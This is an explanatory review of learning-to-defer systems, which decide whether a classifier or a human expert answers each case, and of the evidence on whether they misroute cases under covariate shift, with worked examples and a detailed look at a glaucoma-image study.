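# Do learned deferral systems send the wrong cases to humans when the data shift? The experimental evidence

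## What a learning-to-defer system does and what counts as misrouting

Learning to defer trains a machine-learning system either to predict the answer to a case or to hand the case to a human expert, whose answer then counts as the system's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name, and researchers have since applied the method to data such as chest X-rays, retinal photographs, hate speech and fraud alerts. People and models tend to fail on different cases, so dividing the cases well can produce fewer errors than using either alone. But the system learns from past cases which ones to hand over, so if later cases look different, it may keep cases it gets wrong and hand over cases it would have got right.

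### The parts of the system

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with the example of diagnosing pneumonia from a chest X-ray. A classifier predicts from the image whether the patient has pneumonia. A second component, the rejector, uses the same image to decide whether the system outputs the classifier's prediction or defers to a radiologist and outputs her reading instead. The rejector has to decide before the radiologist has seen the image. She may also know things about the patient that the image does not contain, which is one reason to defer to her.

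Training such a system requires both the correct diagnosis and the radiologist's own answer for each past X-ray. The correct diagnosis might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the answer from a single radiologist outside that group. A system trained on such answers is expert-aware. A system can also be trained without them, using a fixed penalty for every deferral, as if the expert were equally good at everything. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case. They also gave an example where the methods differ, in which a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment and the doctor is even worse. With a fixed penalty, the system would defer these cases because the model is unsure of them, whereas an expert-aware system should keep them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*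 (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, when only errors count, the system should generally defer if the human is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

Researchers build the deferral rule in several ways. Joint (one-stage) training fits the classifier and the rejector together with a single loss, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases the human handles badly. Two-stage training fits the classifier first, then fits the rejector on the classifier's outputs. An uncertainty threshold needs no trained rejector. A separate calculation gives each prediction an uncertainty score, for instance from the disagreement among several networks, and every case above a cut-off goes to the human. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared thresholds with both kinds of training. They hypothesized that a deferral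 rule not learned from the training cases would be more robust to unfamiliar images. An uncertainty threshold takes no account of the human, so it would make the same mistake on the melanomas as a fixed cost.

### What can change after training

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct label given the input x, stays the same. Here the inputs are images. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a typical case. A team trains a model on brain scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients, then wants to use it in clinics with weaker scanners. The clinics' data differ from the training data in both image quality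 and patient age.

A change of scanner may not fit the definition of covariate shift. A noisier image may carry less evidence of the disease, so an image of a given appearance would no longer imply the same probability of disease as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) nevertheless treats a change in the imaging equipment as a subcategory of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues call such a change acquisition shift and distinguish it from a change in the patients. "Out-of-distribution" covers inputs unlike the training data whatever the cause, so it is often the safer description of what an experiment tested.

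A change in the relation between input and label is a different problem, usually called concept shift. *CheXstray* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts death from the chest X-rays of COVID patients. As treatment improves, a patient with the same X-ray becomes more likely to survive, so a model trained at the height of the pandemic makes wrong predictions on images that resemble its training data. An uncertainty score computed from the image gives little indication of these errors.

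The human can also change while the images and the disease stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A rejector fitted to the early readings would send these radiologists too many cases later in the morning. Experts' availability may change as well as their skill. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) varies both, and in its hardest setting an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

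### Four combinations and two kinds of misrouting

On any given case the classifier's answer would be right or wrong, and so would the human's. That makes four combinations.

| | Human would be right | Human would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier would be right** | Right answer on either route; deferring is needless and costs her time | Keep; deferring is needless and produces an error |
| **Classifier would be wrong** | Defer; keeping the case is a missed deferral | Error on either route |

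A missed deferral is a case that the classifier keeps and gets wrong although the human would have got it right. A needless deferral is a case that goes to the human although the classifier would have got it right. If the human also gets it right, the system loses only the human's time, but when the human can take only a limited number of cases, the deferral may also take the place of a case that the classifier gets wrong. If the human gets it wrong, the deferral has turned a right answer into a wrong one. If both the classifier and the human would be wrong, the answer is wrong wherever the rejector sends the case.

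In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) score the same four combinations. A deferred case scores +1 if the human is right and the model would have been wrong, −1 if the human is wrong and the model would have been right, and 0 otherwise. The average score over the deferred cases is the effect of deferral on accuracy for those cases. On ordinary test data from a set of galaxy photographs, with no shift, the average was negative whenever the model kept less than 70% of the cases, because the model was better at the task than the human annotators.

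In a working system, the human answers only the cases she receives, so some misrouting can't be observed directly. If the operator logs the model's predictions for every case, an analyst can count the needless deferrals. But a case the model kept and got wrong is a missed deferral only if the human would have got it right, and she never saw it. To count missed deferrals, a test needs human answers for every case, or an assumption about how often she would have been right.

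### Measures

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier keeps, and the deferral rate is the rest. System accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by classifier or human. If c is the coverage, a the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps and h the human's accuracy on the cases she receives, then

system accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Recent papers still report results in these terms; *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), for example, gives both system error and coverage. Either figure can mislead without the other. Mozannar and Sontag ran an experiment on small everyday photographs, simulating the human by drawing from real annotators' answers. Their best system reached a system accuracy of 96.3% and kept 51.7% of the images for the classifier. A rule that compared separate confidence estimates for the classifier and the human reached 95.1% and kept 79.5%. Their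 system was 1.2 points more accurate but sent more than twice as many images to the human.

Another common measure is the accuracy on kept cases, plotted against the deferral rate. Wundram and Baumgartner use this measure. If the rule picks out cases the classifier would get wrong, the remaining cases are easier for it and the curve rises. Deferring the same number of cases at random leaves the curve flat on average. A falling curve means the rule is removing right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

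However, the curve doesn't account for the human's accuracy. In the melanoma example, the best policy keeps cases that the classifier often gets wrong, because the doctor would do worse on them, so its curve could fall even though it routes cases correctly. A falling curve is strong evidence of misrouting only if the human is no weaker on the cases where the classifier is weak.

### A worked example

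In an invented example, a system faces 1,000 cases, and the human is right on 90% of the cases she receives. Before the shift, the classifier would get 150 of the 1,000 wrong. The rejector defers 200 cases to the human, including 110 of those 150. That leaves 40 errors among the 800 kept cases, so the classifier gets 760 right. The human gets 180 of her 200 right. Together they decide 940 cases correctly, a system accuracy of 94%.

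After the shift, the classifier would get 350 cases wrong. The rejector again defers 200 cases, but only 60 of them are cases the classifier would get wrong. The classifier now gets 510 of its 800 cases right, the human still gets 180 of the 200 deferred cases right, and system accuracy is 69%.

The table compares these results with random deferral and with perfect targeting, which fills the human's 200 slots with the classifier's errors before any other cases.

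| | Classifier's errors | Errors among the 200 deferred | Accuracy on kept cases | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: rejector | 150 | 110 | 95% | 94% |
| Before: random deferral | 150 | 30 | 85% | 86% |
| Before: perfect targeting | 150 | 150 | 100% | 98% |
| After: rejector | 350 | 60 | 63.8% | 69% |
| After: random deferral | 350 | 70 | 65% | 70% |
| After: perfect targeting | 350 | 200 | 81.3% | 83% |

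System accuracy fell by 25 points, but part of that fall would have happened under any deferral rule because the classifier got weaker. Random deferral involves no skill in choosing cases, so its drop from 86% to 70% puts the classifier's part at 16 points. The other 9 points come from the rejector, whose choices put accuracy 8 points above random deferral before the shift and 1 point below it afterward. Perfect targeting gives nearly the same division. Its accuracy fell by 15 points, and the system's shortfall from it grew by 10.

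The share of the accuracy loss attributed to misrouting depends on the baseline. If the rejector had still found 110 errors in its 200 deferrals, system accuracy after the shift would have been 74%, so misrouting would account for only 5 points of the loss. But finding 110 errors is much easier when there are 350 to find than when there are 150. Random deferral at the same rate is a more useful baseline because it accounts for this difference.

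Counts of misrouted cases need similar care. If the human would also have been right on nine in ten of the errors the model kept, missed deferrals rise from 36 to 261. Needless deferrals rise from 90 to 140. Even a rejector that chose perfectly would leave 135 missed deferrals after the shift, because the model makes 350 errors and the human can take only 200 cases. About half of the 261 missed deferrals therefore result from limited human capacity.

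Comparing the system with the classifier alone would hide the problem. The classifier alone is right on 65% of the shifted cases and the system on 69%, so deferral appears to help. The score that Palomba and colleagues use, the average effect of deferral on the deferred cases, is still +20 points. But a human who is right 90% of the time would improve on this classifier on almost any set of cases, and deferring cases at random would have given +25 points.

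The rejector's one-point deficit against random deferral could be due to chance. In about 95% of random draws, the 200 deferred cases would include between 58 and 82 errors, and the rejector's included 60. A single test of this size could therefore support the conclusion that the rejector had lost its skill, but not that it had become worse than random. Accuracy on the kept cases also suggests a loss of skill, since it fell from ten points above the classifier's overall accuracy before the shift to about one point below it afterwards.

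The example also holds the deferral rate at 20%, but a real shift may change that rate. If the system had responded to the unfamiliar cases by deferring 400 of them at random, its accuracy would have been 75%, well above 69%, even though it showed no skill in routing and gave the human twice as much work. Two rules are comparable only at the same deferral rate or with a stated weight on the human's time.

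### Claims of fragility and tests of it

Researchers often write that learned deferral breaks down under distribution shift, but they seldom measure it. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, a two-page summary of a doctoral thesis, Montreuil (2026) states that existing methods are "not robust to distribution shifts" but reports no measurement under covariate shift. The robustness research it describes concerns adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters inputs to misroute cases. Because attackers look for the inputs that do the most harm, results on attacks are weak evidence about the effects of an undirected shift, such as a change of camera.

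The usual benchmarks do not test deferral under data shift. Mozannar and colleagues split each of their datasets at random, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and Palomba and colleagues use the same proportions. A random split produces test cases of the same kind as the training cases. One dataset in *Who Should Predict?* consists of photographs with four levels of added noise, but the system is trained on the same kind of noise it is tested on.

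*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) also states that distribution shifts impair deferral, and follows the claim with experiments in fraud detection. Wundram and Baumgartner tested their hypothesis on corrupted retinal photographs. Few studies have tested such claims directly.

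## Why a deferral rule can fail on unfamiliar inputs: the theoretical case

The best possible deferral rule does not depend on how common each input is. A system that had learned this rule would therefore still route cases correctly after a pure covariate shift, which changes only how often each input appears. Any failure under such a shift must come from the way a real system approximates the rule.

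### The best possible rule

Let f(x) be the classifier's label for input x, y the correct label and m the human's answer. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The zero-one loss that Mozannar and Sontag use counts the wrong final answers:

L(f, r) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

The symbol 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. For each case, either the classifier's term or the human's term applies, so L is the system's error rate.

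The rule that minimizes L follows from looking at one input at a time. If the system keeps x, it does best to output the most probable label, and its chance of error is 1 − max P(y | x). If it defers, the chance of error is 1 − P(m = y | x). It should therefore defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

that is, when the human's chance of being right is at least the probability of the most probable label. The human can beat even a perfect classifier under this rule, because she may know things that x does not contain.

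In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a deferral rule for an existing classifier. In this setting, the system should defer when the classifier's expected loss on an input x exceeds the human's by at least c, the penalty for deferring. They also express deferral as a ratio of two reweighted versions of the data distribution, in which P(x), the frequency of the input, cancels out.

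### What covariate shift leaves unchanged

Neither version of the rule contains P(x), so the rule stays optimal when only P(x) changes, although accuracy can still fall. In an invented example, the classifier is right on 95% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones, while the human is right on 90% of sharp images and 85% of blurred ones. The best rule keeps the sharp images and defers the blurred ones. If the share of blurred images rises from 20% to 80%, system accuracy falls from 93% to 87% and the rule defers four times as many images to the human, but no other rule based on sharpness would do better.

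This result changes if the human still has time for only 20% of all cases. The classifier then has to decide the remaining blurred images, and accuracy drops to 72%. The ranking of cases for deferral stays the same, but the cut-off has to move with the mix of inputs, because the old cut-off will send her too many cases.

The argument also requires the human's accuracy on a given input to stay the same. Mou and colleagues show that if this accuracy changes, as in the mammography example, the optimal rule changes too. A radiologist who loses access to patients' records would be right less often on the same X-rays, so the optimal rule would defer fewer of them.

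### Where the estimates go wrong

A real system has to estimate both probabilities from a finite set of past cases. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) at an unfamiliar x does not change, but the system may have had no past case from which to learn it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews hardness results for learning under shift and concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts needs either assumptions about the structure of the problem or a learner that may decline to act on some inputs. A deferral system does decline some inputs, but it learns to decline those on which the human did better in the training data, and these may not include the unfamiliar ones.

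A model class that is too limited causes a separate problem. If the true boundary between two labels is curved and the classifier is limited to straight lines, the best line is the one that fits the curve where most cases lie. When the cases move, a different line becomes best. A shift can therefore leave a trained system worse than another model in its own class, even if it was trained on plenty of data.

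Learned deferral systems can also route cases badly without any shift. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial task that a linear classifier and a linear rejector can together solve without error, and every earlier training method they tried failed to find a good pair. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate even slightly below 50% on all such tasks unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Poor routing on shifted data is therefore weak evidence that the shift did harm, unless the experimenter also measured routing before the shift.

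### The Mozannar–Sontag loss

The zero-one loss is unsuitable for training a neural network directly. A small change in the network's weights usually changes no decision, so the loss gives no indication of which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth surrogate. The network produces one score for each label and an extra score for deferral, as if "defer" were another label. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If s_y is the share of the correct label and s_defer the share of deferral, the loss on a case is

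−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer.

The first term rewards a high share for the correct label on every case. The second rewards a high share for deferral, but only on cases the human got right. The shares have a fixed total, so the two terms conflict on those cases. On cases the human got wrong, only the first term applies, and raising the correct label's share pushes the deferral share down. The system defers when the deferral score is at least as high as every label's score.

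Suppose that label A has probability 0.6 for some input, label B has 0.4, and the human is right with probability 0.8. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these probabilities, at about 33%, 22% and 44%. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers, as the optimal rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing the loss gives the optimal rule in general, a property called consistency. But the proof assumes a model that can represent any function and reaches the exact minimum of the average loss. It doesn't show how a trained network will score inputs far from its training cases.

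### Extrapolation in one dimension

A constructed example with a single feature x shows how a deferral rule can fail far from the training data. All training cases lie between x = −1 and x = 1. The learned scores are 2x for label A, −2x for label B and a constant 1 for deferral. The system defers only when x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where both labels score below 1. At x = 10 the three scores are 20, −20 and 1. A softmax over these scores gives deferral a probability of about 6 in a billion, so the system keeps the case with near certainty even though x = 10 is far outside the training range.

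A second system has the same scores up to x = 1, but beyond that its deferral score rises as 3x − 2. A neural network with ordinary piecewise-linear units can produce this bend. The two systems agree on every training case, so they have the same training loss. But 3x − 2 exceeds 2x when x is above 2, so the second system defers every case in that range.

| x | First system: share of deferral | Decision | Second system: share of deferral | Decision |
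|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | defer | 56% | defer |
| 0.8 | 35% | keep as A | 35% | keep as A |
| 3 | 0.7% | keep as A | 73% | defer |
| 10 | about 0% | keep as A | 99.97% | defer |

If the cases near x = 10 are mostly B and the human recognizes them, the first system fails to defer cases that it should. If they are mostly A, the second system defers them needlessly. Both possibilities are compatible with covariate shift, and the training data contain no evidence about which is true. Real networks need not extrapolate in either of these ways, but the training loss permits both.

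An uncertainty threshold does not necessarily solve the problem. When the classifier chooses only between A and B, its confidence at x = 10 is practically 100%, so a threshold on that confidence would also fail to send the case to a human. Disagreement among several networks might show that the case is unfamiliar, if the networks extrapolate differently.

### Specialization

Joint training adds another possible weakness, because it lets the classifier neglect the cases that the human will handle. Mozannar and Sontag regard this as an advantage. In their example, the data contain two groups, and both the classifier and the rejector are limited to straight boundaries. The human is always right on the larger group, whose labels no straight line can separate. A classifier trained without accounting for the human is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. A jointly trained classifier can ignore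 the larger group and fit the smaller one, while the rejector learns to tell the groups apart.

They tested the idea on 200 random artificial datasets, each with ten features and 1,000 training cases. Joint training beat a method that compares separately estimated confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). The gain depended on a weight, α, which scales down the classifier's reward for the correct label on cases the human got right. The 6.4-point gain came with α at 0, where the classifier gets no reward for those cases. At 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched the separate method, because the linear model could not both fit the labels and adapt to the human. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that consistency holds only at α = 1, so the setting that benefited most from specialization lacks this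 theoretical guarantee.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that specialization makes a system brittle. In their running example, fraud detection, analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases. If the analysts become unavailable, the classifier has to decide the cases it never learned to decide. It also cannot give an analyst useful advice about a deferred case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) repeat the objection in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They train the classifier on all cases and model the analysts' errors separately.

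This objection concerns a change in the humans' availability, but it also applies to a change in the inputs if the shift leads the rejector to send the classifier the kind of case it used to defer. The classifier would then handle the cases it is worst at, and the same routing mistake would do more harm than with a general-purpose classifier. This extension is plausible, but Leitão and colleagues offer no experiment on either version.

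The strength of the objection also depends on the loss. Leitão and colleagues describe a classifier that receives no correction for its mistakes on deferred cases. This description fits the original method of Madras and colleagues, but the Mozannar–Sontag loss with α = 1 rewards the correct label on every case. A classifier that exactly minimizes this loss gives the most probable label for every case, including those it would defer. With that loss, the classifier would neglect deferred cases only because of limited capacity, limited data or imperfect training.

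Limited capacity is also the main argument in favor of specialization. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) compares the best jointly trained classifier and rejector with a pair trained in two stages, for tasks with two labels. It measures the richness of each model class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the classifier's class has dimension d_C and the rejector's has d_R, the worst-case gap in error rate is between 1/(d_C + 1) and d_R/d_C. A linear classifier on ten features has dimension 11, so for some task and some human, two-stage training gives an error rate at least 8 percentage points higher than joint training. If d_C is a thousand times d_R, the gap is at most 0.1 points.

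These bounds assume that the data have the same distribution in use as in training, so specialization can help on familiar data but hurt after a shift. The bounds give less reason to accept that risk for a large image network, because a rich classifier may gain little from neglecting the cases left to the human. Two-stage training also helps when human answers are scarce, because it can fit the classifier on cases that no human expert has answered.

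Joint training can also weaken a classifier without making the whole system more accurate. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trained systems on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. An ordinary classifier labeled about 91% of images correctly. Under one joint loss, an asymmetric version of the softmax, the classifier's accuracy was 83.1% with 8 experts and 68.0% with 32. System accuracy also fell, from 86.0% to 78.3%. Montreuil and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between the label scores and the expert scores during training. The images were not shifted, but a classifier this weak would offer little protection if the rejector began keeping cases it should defer.

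### Miscalibrated estimates of the human

Verma and Nalisnick found that the original softmax loss itself can lead to invalid estimates of p, the probability that the human is right on a deferred case. At the minimum of the loss, the deferral share, s_defer, equals p/(1 + p), so p can be recovered as s_defer/(1 − s_defer). But if s_defer exceeds one half, the recovered estimate exceeds 1. In the constructed example above, the second system's estimate at x = 10 is about 2,981.

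The fault also appears on ordinary data. Verma and Nalisnick trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five categories and guessed on the others. The estimated probability that the human was right exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images. After they capped the estimates at 1, the expected calibration error (the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy) was 7.58%.

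Their alternative, the one-vs-all loss, turns the task into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each label and one for whether the human is right. With φ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g)), which is small when the score g is high, the loss on a case is

φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_k) + φ(g_defer) if the human was right, or
φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_k) + φ(−g_defer) if she was wrong,

where the sum runs over the incorrect labels. The estimate of the human's accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−g_defer)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This loss is consistent too, and it cut the calibration error to 3.01%. On photographs of skin lesions, with a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time, it also brought the distribution of estimated risks much closer to the true one.

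Better calibration does not necessarily improve routing. A softmax system decides whether to defer by comparing scores, so it can make the correct decision even when its probability estimate is impossible. The one-vs-all loss does not prevent bad extrapolation either. Given the scores in the constructed example, the one-vs-all rule makes the same decisions at x = 10 as the softmax rule, because it compares the same scores. In the first system, its estimate of the human's accuracy at that point would be a believable 73%, but no data would support it. Calibration is an average over the cases used to measure it, so good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee good calibration on others.

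The one-vs-all loss has also been unreliable with several experts. Montreuil and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10H, which adds real annotators' answers to the CIFAR-10 test images. With ten annotators, the classifier's accuracy averaged 79.9% over five random selections of annotators, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They propose a softmax for the labels alone and a separate probability for each expert, which kept the classifier's accuracy at 88.9% or higher. They did not shift the images either.

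### A baseline without shift

Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiment, in which their best system was more accurate but deferred more than twice as many images, is also an early reference point for routing on familiar data. It used CIFAR-10H, which holds about fifty annotators' answers for each of 10,000 images. The simulated human was right 95.2% of the time, ranging from 91.0% on cats to 97.8% on horses. Each of ten trials used a random half of the images to model the human's errors and the other half to test the system. Another 50,000 training images had correct labels but no human answers.

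The first joint method predicted where the human would err on those 50,000 images and trained on the predictions. The second began by training on the images without human answers, then learned when to defer from the smaller set. The confidence method compared separate estimates for the classifier and the human.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, with predicted human errors | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
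| Joint, in two steps | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The confidence method was no more accurate than the human alone, although it reduced her work by about four fifths. The best joint system was about one percentage point more accurate than she was. These figures imply that she was right on about 93% of the images the joint system deferred, compared with 95.2% overall, so it was sending her images that people also find harder. Because the methods deferred at different rates, the table does not show which one was better at selecting cases to defer.

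The advantage of joint training may be larger when data are scarce. With a simulated expert and 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag's system reached 70.1% accuracy and the confidence method 62.3%. They attribute part of the difference to having to train two networks for the confidence method.

Leitão and colleagues note that predicting a human's errors on new images works only if those images resemble the ones she answered. The CIFAR-10H experiment met this condition by splitting its images at random. A deployed system collects new human answers only on the cases it defers, so those answers are a poor basis for correcting its rejector after a shift.

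### Predictions an experiment could test

If deferral rules fail mainly because training data are sparse, changing the proportions of familiar cases should do less harm than introducing unfamiliar ones. An experimenter could test this by training a system on sharp and blurred images, changing the proportions of each in the test data, and then adding a kind of distortion that was absent from training. The system's advantage over random deferral at the same rate should shrink less when the proportions change than when the new distortion is added.

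Extrapolation should also make results vary between training runs. Systems that differ only in their random starting weights could perform alike on ordinary test images and still defer very different shares of shifted images. Some might defer too few images and others too many, so an average over runs could hide both errors.

To test specialization, an experimenter would train the same network jointly and in two stages, then record the classifier's answer on every case, including deferred ones. If Leitão and colleagues' objection extends to shifted inputs, the jointly trained classifier should lose more accuracy than the one trained in two stages on the cases the rejector wrongly keeps. If limited capacity is the reason, the difference should shrink in larger networks.

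Comparing the softmax and one-vs-all losses on the same network would help separate calibration from extrapolation. If the system trained with the one-vs-all loss routed cases better under shift, that would suggest that calibration matters. If both systems still made the same errors on unfamiliar inputs, extrapolation would be the likelier cause. In all of these tests, the human's accuracy on a given kind of input has to stay fixed, because otherwise a change in the human could look like a failure of the rejector.

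## Corrupted retinal images: learned deferral against uncertainty thresholds

Wundram and Baumgartner made the most direct comparison of learned deferral and uncertainty thresholds under shift. They tested two learned methods and five thresholds on retinal photographs, first unaltered and then with added noise or blur. Both learned methods had trouble with the corrupted images, and Wundram and Baumgartner concluded that learned deferral is the less robust approach. However, both methods also had trouble with the unaltered images, and neither used human answers in training.

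### The photographs and the measure

The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibers in the eye, in photographs from the AIROGS screening challenge. About 3% of the 101,442 photographs show glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test set has roughly 10,000 images and 300 cases of glaucoma. Every method used a ResNet50 image network. Because glaucoma was rare in the data, the researchers showed the networks glaucoma images more often during training.

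To create the shift, the researchers corrupted the test photographs with five increasing levels of Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel) and, separately, five levels of Gaussian blur. They considered more realistic faults, but AIROGS already contains most of those that occur naturally. They also tried photographs from a camera that AIROGS had not used, but no method classified them well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile.

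The main measure was balanced accuracy on the kept images, which is the average of the shares of glaucoma images and healthy images classified correctly. A classifier that called every image healthy would have an ordinary accuracy of 97% here but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### The one-stage loss

Like the Mozannar–Sontag method, the one-stage method trains a single network that scores deferral alongside the labels. Its loss comes from Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. They start from the cost of each outcome. A kept case costs 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a deferred case costs c. They rewrite this cost as

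c · 1{output is not y} + (1 − c) · 1{output is neither y nor "defer"}.

With a correct label, both terms are 0. With a wrong label, they add up to 1. Deferral counts only in the first term, which adds c. Replacing each indicator with minus the logarithm of the matching softmax share gives a smooth loss. In Wundram and Baumgartner's version, the loss on an image is

−α log s_y − (1 − α) log(s_y + s_defer).

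The first term rewards only the correct label, while the second rewards both the correct label and deferral, so a low α penalizes deferral only lightly. Wundram and Baumgartner call α the cost of non-deferral, but in Mao and colleagues' formula this coefficient is the cost of deferring.

In expert-aware training, c is 1 on cases the human would get wrong and 0 on the rest, but Wundram and Baumgartner used the same constant for every image. Mao and colleagues' guarantee for this logarithmic version covers only costs based on the expert's errors. For other costs, they recommend different versions, such as one built on the mean absolute error.

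The difference shows up even with only two labels. Suppose label A has probability 0.6 and α is 0.35. Keeping the case leads to an error 40% of the time, while deferring carries a penalty of 0.35, so the system should defer. But the loss is lowest when the network assigns about 45% to A, 26% to B and 29% to deferral, so it keeps the case. If α is above one third, a network that minimized the loss exactly would never defer. At lower values of α, it would still defer the most ambiguous images first, so the flaw affects the deferral rate more than the choice of images.

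### The two-stage method

The two-stage method comes from Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. The first stage trains an ensemble, a set of networks that differ in their random starting weights. Liu and colleagues used 50. They then calculate two measures of uncertainty for each patient. If P_c is the fraction of networks that vote for diagnosis c, the diagnostic entropy is

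−Σ P_c log P_c.

The entropy of the networks' votes is 0 when they all agree and 0.69, its maximum for two diagnoses, when they split evenly. The ensemble entropy uses the networks' probabilities instead of their votes. It is −Σ P_k log P_k, summed over the networks, where P_k is the probability that network k gives to a positive diagnosis.

In the second stage, a small network receives all the probabilities and both entropies, and outputs either a diagnosis or a decision to defer. Its loss is

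−log s_y − β log s_defer.

This is the Mozannar–Sontag loss with a constant β in place of the term that records whether the human was right. A system that minimized it exactly would defer whenever the most probable label had a probability of at most β. β therefore works like an assumed human accuracy that is the same for every case, and raising it should increase deferral.

Liu and colleagues describe the opposite relationship. In one task, they lowered the weight from 1.31 to 1.23, and the deferral rate rose from 38% to 56%. Under the formula as printed, deferring every patient would be optimal at any weight above 1, so their software may have calculated something different. Wundram and Baumgartner plot their results against the networks' actual deferral rates, so if they misstated the direction of the weight's effect, that would not by itself distort their curves.

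The method had worked well on data without shift. On chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, Liu and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.96 by deferring 36% of patients, while a one-stage system had to defer 69% to match it. The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

### The uncertainty thresholds

The five uncertainty scores are:

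| Method | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|
| Softmax | How close one network's probability of glaucoma is to 50% |
| Ensemble | Variance among ten networks trained from different random starts |
| SWAG | Variance among ten networks drawn from a bell curve fitted to the weights that training passes through |
| MC dropout | Variance among ten passes through one network, each with a random 20% of its final features switched off |
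| Bayesian neural network | Variance among ten passes through a network that learns a bell curve for each weight |

Variance measures how much the networks' predictions differ, so it can be low even when every network is uncertain. If all ten networks in an ensemble gave an image a 50% chance of glaucoma, the variance would be zero and the rule would not send the image to a human, although the softmax score would rank it as the most uncertain.

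For each uncertainty method, Wundram and Baumgartner lowered the threshold in 200 steps, which changes the set of deferred images but not the classifier. For each learned method, they trained ten models with different values of α or β and plotted each model as one point on the curve. Both the classifier and the deferral rule therefore change from point to point on a learned curve, and one poor training run can distort its shape.

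This difference was avoidable. In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the test images by the deferral score minus the highest label score, then deferred as many as they wanted from the top. This gave them results at every deferral rate from one trained network.

### Results on ordinary photographs

The results below show how well each method classified the ordinary test images without deferral. For the learned methods, Wundram and Baumgartner used a model that deferred nothing. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random glaucoma image higher than a random healthy one.

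| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Healthy images correct | Glaucoma images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 73.5% | 97.6% | 49.4% |
| Softmax | 0.810 | 73.5% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 76.6% | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.799 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 39.0% |
| MC dropout | 0.827 | 76.6% | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| One-stage learned deferral | 0.836 | 74.6% | 85.0% | 64.3% |
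| Two-stage learned deferral | 0.818 | 71.1% | 98.1% | 44.2% |

The two shares for SWAG average 77.7%, so its reported balanced accuracy of 76.6% is probably an error. With only about 300 glaucoma images, chance could move any of these balanced accuracies by almost three points either way. The learned methods were not clearly worse classifiers than the others, so weak classification doesn't explain their trouble with deferral.

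That problem was already present on the ordinary photographs. Both learned curves rose at first, as they should, but one began to decline at around 15% deferral and the other at around 40%. Small changes in α or β caused large changes in the deferral rate, which made high deferral rates hard to reach. The two-stage method also deferred mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner describe this as an unwanted shortcut.

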